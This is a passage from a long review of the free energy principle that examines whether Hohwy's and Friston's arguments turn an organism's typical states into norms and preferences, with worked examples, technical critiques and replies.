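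Hohwy's 2014 paper also draws the boundary around the brain, which fits poorly with the claim about mammals. It counts the rest of the body, along with the outside world, among the hidden causes that the brain has to infer. Core temperature is then a fact about the brain's surroundings, so a preference for 37 °C is not obviously a preference about what the brain itself is. His later work suits the argument better because it is about self-organising systems in general, with cell membranes and skin as examples of their boundaries.

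Others took up the term. Friston cites the 2014 paper, and Parr and colleagues used "self-evidence" to say which observations a creature prefers. Hohwy later used the term in an argument about norms.

### A rule that fits anything

In *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, Hohwy (2020) starts from Friston's remark that a system cannot know whether its sensations are surprising. To know directly which of its states are typical, the system would have to average over endless copies of itself in every possible state, which no finite creature can do.

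Labelling each sensation as expected or unexpected, as engineers label examples in supervised learning, would not give the system its own understanding of right and wrong answers. Any such understanding would still be the teacher's, because the labels would reach the system as further sensations that it would have to interpret.

Alternatively, someone could build the information into the system's wiring, so that certain inputs simply cause certain reactions. Hohwy objects that this removes the difference between applying a model correctly and applying it incorrectly. He imagines a system that has always responded to dogs with the inference "dog", and then meets a sheep and again infers "dog". This seems to be a mistake, but it would be correct if the system's concept had been dog-or-sheep all along. The system's past behaviour fits both concepts, and so does its wiring, which determines what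 it would do on meeting a sheep but not what it should do.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same difficulty about following rules, remarking that no rule could determine a course of action because any course of action can be made to accord with some rule. Saul Kripke later developed this into a general scepticism about meaning, on which no fact about a person, described without norms, settles what they mean by a word. Hohwy finds versions of the problem in neuroscience, machine learning and decision theory, where the complete class theorem allows one to interpret any behaviour as optimal under some prior beliefs.

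In one of Hohwy's examples, a body has a set point for heart rate and avoids whatever would push the rate above it, but on one occasion the rate goes higher. He asks what fact about the organism makes this a violation, rather than conformity to a more complicated set point that allowed for the higher rate on that occasion. If no fact does, then a preference for a moderate heart rate only describes what the heart has done so far.

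A thermostat gets its standard from a person. The room is too cold because somebody wanted it to be 20 °C. Nobody has decided what an animal's temperature or heart rate should be, so if the animal has a standard, it must come from the animal itself. Hohwy calls a system *self-supervised* if it can learn and infer by such a standard, without labels or a teacher.

### From existing to inferring well

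Hohwy's solution has the following steps.

1. For a self-organising system, to exist is to keep revisiting a limited set of states instead of dispersing through all the states it could be in.
2. The states that it tends to visit define its model, and relative to that model some sensations are probable and others improbable.
3. Conditions change, so a system that persists must act to keep its surprisal low.
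4. It can't calculate surprisal, but it can lower free energy, which depends only on things available to it.
5. Lowering free energy brings its guesses about the causes of its sensations closer to the ones that Bayes' rule prescribes, and Bayes' rule is a norm.
6. What the system would do, given how it is built, is therefore also what it should do, at least on average, and both follow from its existing.

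Hohwy illustrates the second step with a system that could be in any of innumerable states but is usually in one of those numbered 17 to 21. Finding it in state 87 would be surprising, which he calls a trivial consequence of his concept of existence. The norm enters at the fifth step. Bayes' rule specifies how much weight to give to new evidence and how much to prior belief, and someone who gives either too much weight reaches false conclusions. The system has no access to the correct answer but can approach it by adjusting its own guess. Hohwy therefore thinks he can describe the whole process in causal terms without assuming that the system already understands what it is aiming at.

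Hohwy presents this as conceptual analysis combined with mathematics. Experiments can test particular theories of how a brain lowers its free energy, but they could not refute the analysis itself, so his case for accepting the principle is pragmatic. Anyone who thinks philosophy and cognitive science have to explain how a creature can learn without a teacher has reason to adopt a principle that would explain it. A critic can still reject the analysis. Hohwy allows that there may be other concepts of biological existence, and Nave objects to defining an organism by the stability of a fixed set of variables.

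An obvious objection to Hohwy is that "minimise free energy" is itself a rule, so one can ask what makes it the rule the system is following. Hohwy answers that following this rule is the same as existing. Wittgenstein wrote that when his justifications run out he has reached bedrock and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." Hohwy interprets the bedrock as the system's continued sampling of the states it expects, and adds that this activity counts as normative because it approximates Bayes' rule.

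### Room for mistakes

A system is subject to a norm only if it can fail to do what it should. Hohwy leaves room for error by requiring free energy to fall only on average and over time. It can rise for a while as the system tries guesses that turn out to be poor. A system that should infer "dog" for all and only dogs, and generally does, can still infer "dog" when it meets a sheep.

Suppose a shape appears in the fog, and the system's model gives a probability of 0.8 that it is a dog and 0.2 that it is a sheep (all the numbers here are invented). The shape looks woolly, which has a probability of 0.1 if it is a dog and 0.9 if it is a sheep. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a sheep should rise to 0.69.

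| What the system's model contains | Its guess on seeing wool | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and sheep | 0.8 dog, 0.2 sheep | 1.86 |
| Dogs and sheep | 0.31 dog, 0.69 sheep | 1.35 |
| Only "dog-or-sheep" | Certainly a dog-or-sheep | 1.35 |

The first two rows support Hohwy. The system makes an error relative to its own model by sticking to its original guess. The error adds about half a nat to its free energy, and detecting it requires no teacher. The third row is less favourable to him. It describes a system with a single concept, under which wool has the same overall probability, 0.26. This system can't be wrong about sheep, and its free energy is as low as that of a system that distinguishes the two animals and gets the answer right. So free energy measures how well a guess fits a given model, but here it doesn't settle which model the system has, which was the original question.

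Hohwy could reply that one glimpse in the fog is too little evidence. Dogs bark and sheep bleat, so a system that can't tell them apart will keep predicting their sounds and movements less well than it could. Over time, lowering free energy favours a model that distinguishes them. This is a reasonable answer when the difference affects what the system senses later, but otherwise the ambiguity remains. Hohwy says in a note that the principle could allow odd concepts such as dog-or-sheep if they helped to lower free energy. He concedes that his solution would be only partial if such concepts are legitimate but don't help in this way. He also leaves open whether breaking the Bayesian norm is the same as misrepresenting the world, since his argument needs only that a norm can be broken.

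The heart-rate example is harder for Hohwy. According to the second step, the states that a system tends to visit define its model, so if a person's heart has been racing for ten years, the high rate is now expected and a normal one would be a departure. A doctor would say that the heart had been beating too fast for the whole ten years. Hohwy's standard can identify a temporary deviation from what is typical, but not a typical state that is bad for the person in it. He assesses free energy over whatever period is appropriate for the organism and leaves the choice of that period for further work. Even over a longer period, the standard wouldn't identify a racing heart as a deviation in someone who has had it since birth.

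Temporary deviation also seems too common to be enough for a mistake. A hanging pendulum gradually returns to its usual position after someone nudges it, but nobody thinks that the pendulum made a mistake. Hohwy considers a similar case when he compares the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle, from which physicists derive the path of a projectile. The projectile conforms to Hamilton's principle without computing anything. He suggests that genuine self-organisers differ because they can model the free energy to be expected from different courses of action and choose between them, and he leaves open whether artificial systems that run active inference display real normativity. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a capacity for planning, and not existence alone, distinguishes mistakes from other deviations.

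### Why survival is not the goal

Hohwy denies that animals keep surprisal low *in order to* survive. On his view, saying that an animal minimises surprisal in order to exist is rather like saying that a man stays unmarried in order to be a bachelor. If low surprisal were a means to survival, one would have to explain how the system came to have survival as its end. Teleosemantics, a family of theories developed by Ruth Millikan and others, explains this by evolutionary history, so that a state represents whatever natural selection preserved it for representing. Hohwy thinks that these theories assume a known goal, whereas his account allows systems to infer their own goals. Such theories also imply that a self-organising system could exist without minimising surprisal if it had evolved some other way of lasting, which his analysis of existence rules out.

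This keeps the argument free of assigned goals, but it also means that Hohwy can't use the simplest explanation of the famine. A believer in teleosemantics can say that hunger drives an animal to eat because ancestors who ate when they were hungry left more offspring, however hungry this particular animal has usually been. Hohwy can accept this as biology, but not as the source of the norm. He has to derive the norm from the states that the animal tends to visit, and in a long famine those are hungry ones. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* answers the dark room problem by saying that it depends on the model. This answer has the same limitation, because we can know that an animal self-evidences without knowing whether being well fed is in its model.

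### Does a norm of belief give an animal a preference?

Bayes' rule is a standard for beliefs, whereas the claim about organisms is that they prefer some states to others. The ISPSM's symposium announcement lists, among its topics, whether the norms that govern our grip on the world are biological or epistemic. Hohwy's argument starts from an organism's existence and arrives at an epistemic norm, but it still has to connect that norm to the organism's preferences.

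Hohwy described a case that shows the gap. You are sinking towards the bottom of the sea with something heavy tied to your feet, and you perceive this accurately. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the passage and comment that a perfect hypothesis about your situation is useless unless it specifies which action would help, such as cutting the rope with the knife in your pocket. You have met the Bayesian norm completely, because your guess about the causes of your sensations is correct, but you are still drowning. As with the cold animal that correctly identified the wind as the cause, only surprisal is left, so that term has to contain any preference for breathing air.

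Hohwy agrees that perception alone can't keep anything alive, and he extends the norm to action. A cold animal, or a person deciding whether to put on a coat, compares the states each course of action would lead to with the states it expects to be in, and chooses the action that brings the two closest together. Perception and action use the same measure of divergence, but this doesn't show that they share a norm, because they adjust different things. In perception the guess has to change to fit the evidence, whereas in action the evidence has to change to fit the expectation, and the comparison doesn't show whether the expectation was a good one to have. Bayes' rule requires a forecaster who predicted rain to consider it less likely when the sky clears, but it doesn't require the forecaster to try to make it rain.

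The preference therefore depends on a separate assumption, that some expectations serve as goals. Friston and his co-authors state it openly in *The anatomy of choice* (2013), where the prior beliefs in an agent's model “specify the attracting states (goals) that action will seek out”. On that assumption, an animal whose model gives a high probability to 37 °C has 37 °C as a goal. But Bayes' rule does not imply that assumption. Kypreos (2026) makes a similar complaint about the free energy principle as a whole in *From Negentropy to Norms*, arguing that norms and values can enter its models as encoded expectations without emerging from the structure of the model.

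*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, distinguishes two sides of a good fit between model and world. On the descriptive side, the model accounts for the system's sensations. On the prescriptive side, the system obtains the sensations that it prefers, “given that they are less surprising”. The 2026 review of the book welcomes the distinction but doubts that what an organism values can be redescribed as a belief about what is likely to happen. On the reviewer's view, a bacterium values food in the sense that it actively swims towards it. Beliefs about probability seem to require a much more sophisticated creature. Hohwy could answer that he uses "belief" in a technical sense that doesn't imply thought. That answers the objection about the bacterium, but it weakens the appeal to Bayes' rule, which is most clearly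 a norm for creatures that can weigh evidence. In his notes, Hohwy expects that the free energy principle will eventually change what we mean by words such as "inference" and "representation".

### From "must" to "ought"

Hohwy describes the "must" in "a self-organising system must minimise free energy" as one of conceptual analysis and mathematics. That makes it the same kind of "must" as in "a triangle must have three sides", and it would be odd to say that a triangle ought to have three sides. Hohwy is aware of this difficulty, and says that he isn't reducing "should" to "would" but reducing both to the "is" of existence.

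So nothing can break the basic norm for long. Hohwy says that a system whose actions keep leading to surprising states is ceasing to exist, and once it has, the norm has nothing to apply to. Any system that has lasted has met the norm on average, because it has lasted. This makes it hard to find fault with a whole life. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. If a salmon ought to do what keeps it in existence, the journey is a mistake. If its model includes the journey, the journey is what it ought to do, but then the norm is to live as salmon do, which isn't the same as continuing to exist. Most people would find the second answer more plausible, and it fits the claim that an organism's preferences depend on the kind of organism it is. But it relies on knowledge of salmon and can't be derived from the idea of existence.

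Philosophers have had a similar argument about human action. *Constitutivists* try to derive reasons for acting from what it is to be an agent. Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that agents constitute themselves through their actions and so are committed to doing it well. The usual comparison is with chess, where a player has to move the bishop diagonally because otherwise they are playing something else.

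In 2006 David Enoch replied that a person can be content to play something else. He imagined a *shmagent*, a being that lacks whatever constitutivists consider essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. The shmagent asks why it should be an agent. Enoch argued that if it has no reason to be one, it can ignore the standards of agency, and if it has a reason, that reason is a norm that constitutivists haven't explained. He thought the same objection would apply to attempts to derive the norms of belief from what it is to believe something.

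Enoch aimed this objection at theories of human agency, and the extension to Hohwy is this reference's own. Hohwy has a better first reply than Korsgaard, because a shmagent still exists and can ask its question. On Hohwy's analysis, a system that stopped self-evidencing would no longer exist as a self-organising system, so no creature could opt out and carry on in some slightly different way.

That shows that the norm is inescapable, as gravity is, but not that anyone has a reason to comply with it. A person can also question whether to comply while still self-evidencing. A hunger striker, for example, knows what her body needs to stay alive and is asking whether she ought to provide it. She can accept that living things exist by keeping their free energy low and still refuse food, because explaining what existence consists in doesn't answer whether she should go on existing.

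A defender might give up trying to answer the hunger striker. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to supply a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even without one. Similarly, Hohwy could say that his norm applies to a system for as long as it exists, whether or not its existence is good.

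This is probably the most defensible version of his argument, and it may be all he needs for the dog and the sheep. A system that makes inferences can be judged by how well it makes them, and nobody has to show that making inferences is worthwhile before calling one wrong. The argument establishes less about preferences. A mammal has to stay near 37 °C if it is to remain a mammal, and Enoch could accept that conditional. Kypreos acknowledges this kind of limit in a theory of agency that also begins with persistence. On that theory, an agent should take the option with the greatest expected net gain *given* its aim of persisting. Kypreos says that this doesn't bridge the gap David Hume pointed out between what is and what ought to be.

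### *The Self-Evidencing Agent*

Hohwy develops these ideas at book length in *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026). In the introduction he distinguishes two approaches. Researchers on the "low road" study perception, attention and other phenomena one at a time and notice how often prediction seems to be involved. Hohwy takes the "high road", which starts from an analysis of what it is for a self-organising thing to exist and derives the rest from that. He grants that the case is only as strong as each step of the derivation, so the weakness at the second step affects the later chapters.

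The book returns to Hempel's and Lipton's work on explanation and gives inference to the best explanation a larger role. Hohwy argues that this kind of inference already involves the trade-offs required to minimise free energy, such as the one between accuracy and complexity. An explanation that fits every detail of the evidence but needs a dozen special assumptions is poor, and free energy penalises it for the same reason. He treats decisions similarly, as *inference to the best decision*. An agent tries out possible courses of action under the constraints of its model and keeps improving on them, without a fixed procedure that guarantees the ideal choice. Two reasonable people who start from different models can therefore end up living very differently. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, he says that treating agents in this way unifies normative and descriptive approaches to behaviour.

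In Chapter 5, Hohwy responds to the worry that self-evidencing is viciously circular. He argues that a self-serving model can also be accurate, and that self-evidencing agents are sometimes wrong, but not always. This is the right kind of answer to the problem of the householder who makes the footprint, because an animal that misjudged its surroundings too badly would fail to bring about the states it expects. But the argument supports only as much accuracy as successful action requires, and Baltieri and Buckley's simulated agent suggests that a distortion can sometimes serve better than the truth.

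Hohwy says more about what an agent is in the book than in the papers. He equates the agent with its whole internal model, and what we ordinarily call the self with the part of the model that represents causes originating within us. He also thinks that people can explore and shape their own preferences by acting to gather evidence about that part, make it clearer and sometimes change it. So even on his account, some preferences can change while the person continues to exist, and anyone who derives preferences from what an agent is has to specify which ones the argument covers. The argument is much more plausible for a preference for oxygen than for a preference for living by the sea.

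In chapter 8, on value, Hohwy holds that the basic outcome of action is reduced uncertainty, and that both utility, in the economist's sense of what an agent tries to get, and the value of finding things out emerge from this. He then asks whether a theory so focused on the self makes agents inherently egotistical. He answers that value and ethics “cannot arise inherently from self-evidencing”, although self-evidencing has a place for them, and that democratic discourse plays an important part in supplying them.

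This answer is easier to reconcile with the 2020 paper if the "should" in that paper is a standard for inference, not an unconditional reason for an agent to continue existing. If existing did give an agent such a reason, at least one value, the agent's own survival, would arise from self-evidencing after all. On the inferential reading, a tapeworm could have a constitutive preference for the conditions inside its host's gut, and nothing would follow about whether it ought to have those conditions.

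## Whether the mathematics turns typical states into preferred ones, 2013 to 2023

Hohwy needs a reason to treat the states an organism tends to visit as its goals, and Bayes' rule doesn't provide one. Friston looked for the reason in physics. If any system that persists must move towards its most probable states, its equations of motion may already contain its preferences.

### From a steady state to apparent inference

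In early versions of his argument, Friston held that a system that failed to minimise free energy couldn't exist, because its states would spread out without limit. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) found this somewhat tautological. He argued instead that any system that does exist will appear to minimise free energy, and offered a "heuristic proof".

1. The system is *ergodic*, which means that the proportion of time it spends in each state settles down if one watches for long enough. That proportion is then the probability of finding it in that state at a random moment.
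2. The system has a Markov blanket of sensory and active states.
3. Like anything in a steady state, it tends to climb towards more probable states, by a route that Friston compares to a winding mountain path.
4. The internal and active states climb in this way even though nothing outside affects them directly, so they behave as if they knew what was outside.
5. If each internal state stands for a guess about the outside, the climb is also a descent in free energy, and the internal states appear to be inferring the causes of what the system senses.

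Any claim about preferences has to rest on the climb towards probable states, and a case with one variable shows what that involves. Suppose an animal's temperature x drifts back towards 37 °C at a rate proportional to its distance from 37, while random disturbances ω push it up and down:

dx/dt = −k(x − 37) + ω

If Γ is the strength of the disturbances, the temperature settles into a bell-shaped distribution centred on 37 °C, with a variance of Γ/k. Surprisal rises with the square of the distance from 37, and multiplying its slope by −Γ gives the original drift, −k(x − 37). With k at 0.5 per hour and Γ at 0.045, the standard deviation is 0.3 °C, and an animal at 38 °C initially tends to cool at half a degree an hour.

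The drift moves the animal's temperature towards higher density, as Friston says, but only because the density was calculated from the drift. If an illness made the same animal regulate its temperature around 39 °C, the density would be centred on 39 °C and the drift would move the temperature towards that peak just as reliably. The density also depends on the animal's environment, because harsher weather would increase Γ and widen it.

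Friston uses an average to explain how the inside can seem to have information about an outside it never touches. When a cell's membrane is in a given state, some conditions outside are more likely than others, and the average motion of the cell's interior reflects how likely each one is.

Friston illustrated the proof with a simulated primordial soup of 128 subsystems. Each was something like a large molecule, with a position, a velocity and three chemical variables that fluctuated chaotically. Subsystems affected their neighbours, and an external force pulled them all towards the centre. After 2,048 simulated seconds, he took the eight most interconnected subsystems as the inside and worked out which others formed their blanket. The active subsystems had gathered underneath the sensory ones, like the skeleton of a cell under its membrane.

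The chemical activity of the inside also predicted some movements outside. As a control, Friston repeated the analysis with the movements of the 82 external subsystems reversed in time. Five subsystems were more predictable than any in the control, and the most predictable was the one furthest from the inside. He then stopped the active, sensory or internal subsystems from chemically influencing their neighbours, and the structure fell apart in each case.

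The damage test is the most relevant result here because it shows that the arrangement depended on what its parts were doing, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was a goal. Friston's equations supplied the force that kept the subsystems close enough to interact, and with other settings the soup behaved like a gas, formed something like a crystal or never settled. Friston compares the link between inside and outside to the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw fall into step because they hung from the same beam, and few people would say that either clock had synchrony as a goal.

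### Expected free energy and the step to preferences

Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, extended the argument to systems that appear to plan. A *policy* is a course of action, and its *expected free energy*, G, is the sum of two terms:

G = risk + ambiguity

risk = KL( Q(η | policy) ‖ P(η) )

ambiguity = the average of −ln p(s | η) under Q

Q(η | policy) is the probability of each outside state η if the system follows the policy, and P(η) is the preferred distribution over those states. Risk measures how far the predicted states depart from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the sensations s would be even if one knew their causes. A route through fog is ambiguous because the same wolf could look many different ways. The probability that the system follows a policy falls exponentially as the policy's G rises.

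Friston represents a system's preferences entirely by a probability density, P. For a system in a steady state, P is the steady-state density, which in active inference “corresponds to the prior preferences” over external states. He interprets this density in two ways. A statistician can read it as a generative model that explains the system's sensations. It also looks like a specification of the states that the system "aspires to" when someone asks what the system will do next, though Friston is careful to say only that it looks this way.

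He supports the step with a proof that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future action. The proof applies once enough time has passed for the predicted states to match the steady state and effectively stop depending on where the system started. Under that condition, a low expected free energy guarantees that an action isn't very unusual for the system. This guarantee describes what the system commonly does, and it would hold whether or not the system was trying to achieve anything.

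Friston then reverses the derivation. A modeller can start with any density and calculate motion that leads to it, instead of calculating the density from the motion. He calls this a pragmatic move, and programmers use it to write preferences into simulated agents. P can therefore stand either for a record of what a system has done or for a goal that someone has stipulated. The formula is the same in both cases, so using it successfully with stipulated goals doesn't show that a record of past behaviour is also a set of goals.

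### Typical, viable and pursued states

Several writers readily link how often an organism is in a state to how good that state is for it. According to *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, to live is to revisit some characteristic states. *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition* explains adaptive fitness partly in terms of ergodicity. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) says that active states steer a system back to its stationary state after a disturbance, and that the stationary state defines the system's "preferred states".

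These descriptions can conflate three things that differ even in ordinary cases: how often an animal is in a state, whether it can survive in it, and whether it tries to get there.

| State | Is the animal often in it? | Can it go on living in it? | Does it pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wild rabbit feeding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wild rabbit living in a hutch | No | Yes | No |
| Hunger during a long famine | Yes | For a time | No |
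| Mating, in most animals | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Pacific salmon spawning | Once | No | Yes |

All three answers are the same for the feeding rabbit, so examples of healthy animals doing familiar things make the inference from typical states to preferred ones seem more reliable than it is.

The difference affects which policy the formula selects. Suppose an animal's temperature has been within a safe range 90% of the time and outside it 10%, and these frequencies serve as P. Suppose also that ambiguity is zero, so G is just the risk. Risk is the average surprisal of the predicted states minus their entropy, which measures how varied they are. All figures below except those in the first column are in nats, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

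| Predicted time in range / out of range | Average surprisal | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

The policy that always keeps the animal safe has a higher risk than the 80/20 policy, which leaves it too hot or too cold a fifth of the time. The 90/10 policy has the lowest risk because it repeats the animal's past record exactly. Any departure from what is typical increases the risk, even when the animal does better than usual. Without the 90/10 policy, the animal would choose the 80/20 policy about 39% of the time, the completely safe one 37% and the 50/50 one 24%.

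Ranking the policies by average surprisal would put the safest one first. But in the earlier dark room example, the same measure made it best for an animal never to stop feeding. Subtracting the entropy solves that problem by giving credit for variety, including the variety that comes from sometimes being dangerously cold.

In *First principles in the life sciences*, Colombo and Wright quote two cases from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw in which something unusual may be good for an animal. A wolf that eats deer only because its ancestors usually did should eat no more than usual when deer suddenly become plentiful. By the same reasoning, the first amphibian to leave the water should perhaps have dived straight back in.

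A defender could object that two temperature bands leave out too much. An animal might keep its temperature safe by never leaving its burrow, and then starve. If so, the danger of starvation would be a good reason to reject that policy, but the policies in the example differ only in how long they keep the animal within the safe range.

A better reply is that an animal's preferences may give the safe range a higher probability than its past frequency. If P gives the safe range a probability of 0.999, the risk of the completely safe policy falls to 0.001, compared with 0.882 for the 80/20 policy and 2.761 for the 50/50 policy. This is the right order, but the reply still needs a reason for using 0.999 when the animal has been in range only 90% of the time.

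Sharpening the frequencies exaggerates whatever is typical, whether or not it is good for the animal. For example, cubing 0.90 and 0.10 and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 0.9986 and 0.0014. The same procedure would assign a 729-to-1 preference for hunger to an animal that had been hungry nine days out of ten.

Removing the random disturbances is a more principled approach, because it separates the effects of the animal's own regulation from those of the weather. In the one-variable example, the density then shrinks to a single point at 37 °C, but for the animal whose illness makes it regulate around 39 °C, it shrinks to a point at 39 °C.

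Natural selection might have given animals preferences sharper than the frequencies of the states they occupy, because ancestors that returned quickly to safe temperatures left more offspring. Alternatively, one could define P directly by how well an animal can survive in each state. Both suggestions are plausible and can rank the states correctly. But under either one, survival or reproduction determines what the animal prefers, and the steady-state density is at most a rough guide to those preferences.

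### An organism as a set of states

Colombo and Wright examine the definition of the phenotype that this part of the argument depends on. They quote Friston's description of it as a “repertoire of physiological and sensory states” possible for an organism. Friston and others also identify it with an *attracting set*, the states towards which a system tends to evolve from many different starting points. The first definition is closer to the organism's viable states, and the second is closer to its typical ones. Someone who uses both can move from claims about which states an organism can survive in to claims about which states it is often in, without arguing for the step.

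In Colombo and Wright's reconstruction, several of the links between physics and biology are definitions. For instance, writers on the principle define an adaptive system as one that minimises its average surprisal. Colombo and Wright also point out a problem with equating survival with staying in a narrow region of possible states, as Ashby's essential variables suggest. If leaving the region is death, it is hard to say how an animal could leave and come back, yet an animal that spends a tenth of its time out of range does so regularly.

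They also ask what the probabilities are. If they are frequencies, one has to choose whether to count the states of this rabbit, of rabbits in this warren or of every rabbit that has ever lived. If they are degrees of belief, the account suits animals that can have beliefs, but it makes little sense to attribute beliefs to an amoeba. The claim about preferences seems to need something of both. The probabilities must be facts about the organism rather than values someone has assigned, but they must also guide what it does, which a high frequency alone doesn't do.

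Biologists who study organisms as organised wholes also object to ergodicity. Stuart Kauffman, whom Colombo and Wright quote, points out that the world will never produce every possible protein of length 200, let alone every possible organ or organism. Friston's defenders reply that having an attracting set implies ergodicity. That reply depends on organisms having such a set, but some critics deny that an organism has even a fixed range of possible states.

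### What the critics found in the derivation

The difficulty about frequencies would remain even if every step of the derivation were correct. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that some steps in the 2013 version were incorrect.

Writers were using two different definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The second requires that they be statistically independent, given the blanket's present state. Friston's argument needs both, but Biehl and colleagues used simple systems of four variables to prove that neither implies the other.

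Suppose someone heats and cools a metal plate that separates two large tanks of water, and each tank exchanges heat only with the plate. After a long period of heating, the plate cools quickly, but both tanks are still warm. Someone who knows the plate's present temperature can still learn something about one tank by putting a hand in the other. All the influence passed through the plate, but the tanks are not statistically independent given its present temperature.

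Even when both conditions hold, Biehl and colleagues found systems whose motion can't be rewritten as a descent in free energy in the way the proof required. They also found that when the motion can be rewritten this way, the guess encoded by the internal states may be arbitrarily far from the correct one. Friston had argued that the gap between the two guesses doesn't change as the internal states change, so it must be at its minimum, and that this minimum must be zero, but a constant gap has no lowest point and can be any size.

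This matters to Hohwy because his norm depends on the system's guesses getting closer to the ones Bayes' rule prescribes. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept some of the criticisms but deny that any undermines the principle. They restrict it to systems in which the blanket results from *sparse coupling*, meaning that no state is influenced by all the others, and acknowledge that early papers didn't state this explicitly. They argue that the size of the gap doesn't matter if it is constant, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change the slopes that describe the motion.

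They also say that nothing guarantees that the gap is constant. If the gap is constant, their answer works as a description of how the system moves. But that isn't enough for Hohwy, because a system could move exactly as the inference reading predicts while its guesses stayed equally wrong.

Friston and colleagues add that inference appears only on average. In this version, the guess about the outside corresponds to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the system's actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues had already commented on a similar version that used the most likely internal state. That state can be calculated from the blanket alone, so it isn't clear that the inside, rather than the blanket, encodes the guess. They regard this as a different proposal. Their technical objections don't apply to it, or to models that simply assume an agent that minimises free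 energy, which include most active inference simulations.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the conditions. They studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that could show the required behaviour, and found that the conditions held for only a very narrow range of settings. To meet them, a system needed a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have. Since the conditions rarely held in these simple systems, Aguilera and colleagues thought they were unlikely to hold more widely in complicated ones.

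Aguilera and colleagues also found that the derivation describes only the average motion of a system over all the occasions on which its blanket is in a certain state. Two animals might have the same skin temperature, one because it has just come in from the cold and the other because it is recovering from a fever. What each animal does next depends on its history, so the average may not describe either one. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which reveals little about any particular organism.

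Defenders published several comments in 2022. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about the motion of a system's most likely state, but argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, particularly their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, considered the critics' derivations largely correct on two points but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a path-based version would do better.

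### From states to paths

A *path* is the course a system takes over a period of time. Friston and colleagues (2022) give the surprisal of a path, which physicists call its *action*, as −ln p(path | starting state). A blanket over paths requires the history of the inside to be independent of the history of the outside, given the history of the blanket. The two tanks of water meet this condition. Someone who knew both tanks' starting temperatures and had a complete record of the plate's temperature would learn nothing more about one tank by feeling the other.

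Da Costa, whose thesis Friston co-supervised, at first regarded the principle as a physicist's intuition without rigorous foundations. By 2023 he considered a blanket over paths to be the proper way to define a thing's boundary. He describes a conjecture that, in systems with enough variables and nonlinear interactions, a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states. Mathematicians have proved parts of it. If it is true in general, the narrow range that Aguilera and colleagues found may be peculiar to simple systems. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023) uses paths to distinguish several kinds of particle.

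Using paths makes the boundary easier to define and doesn't require a steady state, but it weakens the connection with preferences. The most likely path is the one a system would follow without random disturbances. That path may lead a healthy animal to food, but it leads an animal with a fatal disease to death, so treating the most likely path as the preferred one implies that the dying animal prefers to die.

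The version based on states at least connected low average surprisal with staying within a limited range. In Friston and colleagues' simplified calculation, the average surprisal of paths from a given starting state depends only on the length of time and the strength of the disturbances. So if two animals face the same disturbances for the same length of time, their paths have the same average surprisal, even if one regulates its temperature closely and the other hardly at all. A defender can consider only paths that keep the animal within certain states, but then has to say which states and why.

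### When beliefs and preferences produce the same behaviour

Observing what an animal does isn't enough to show that its typical states are its preferences, even if it behaves exactly as it would if they were. The *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, helps to explain why.

A rule for making decisions is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Wald showed that under certain conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible situations, anyone who follows an admissible rule acts as if they had some prior beliefs and were minimising their expected loss. In the theorem, the losses are known and only the beliefs have to be chosen to match the behaviour. If the losses are unknown too, many combinations of beliefs and losses match the same behaviour.

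Suppose two animals are drinking when they hear a rustle, which could be a predator or the wind. Each has to decide whether to stay or flee.

| | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a predator | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of staying if there is a predator | 50 | 20 |
| Cost of fleeing if there isn't | 5 | 8 |
| Expected cost of staying | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of fleeing | 4 | 4 |

Animal A thinks a predator is unlikely but has a lot to lose, while animal B thinks one is more likely but has less to lose. Both flee, and both would respond in the same way to any further sound, because the new evidence would multiply their expected losses by the same factors. An observer could watch them for years without learning which animal thought a predator more likely and which had more to lose.

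Active inference uses this freedom when it represents a desire for warmth as a high prior probability of being warm. This is mathematically valid, but a description that gives the animal an ordinary forecast of its temperature and a separate desire for warmth can predict the same behaviour. So although an expectation can serve as a preference in a model, it doesn't follow that the animal's preferences are expectations, still less that they come from how often it has been in each state.

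An experimenter could try to distinguish the animals by making an encounter with a predator worse. If this added 10 to the loss from an encounter, the expected loss from staying would rise to 12 for animal A and 15 for animal B, and some sounds would then make B flee and A stay. But to know that the change added 10 for both animals, the experimenter would already have to know something about what they wanted.

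## Pebbles, plants and the role of a system's own activity, 2007 to 2023

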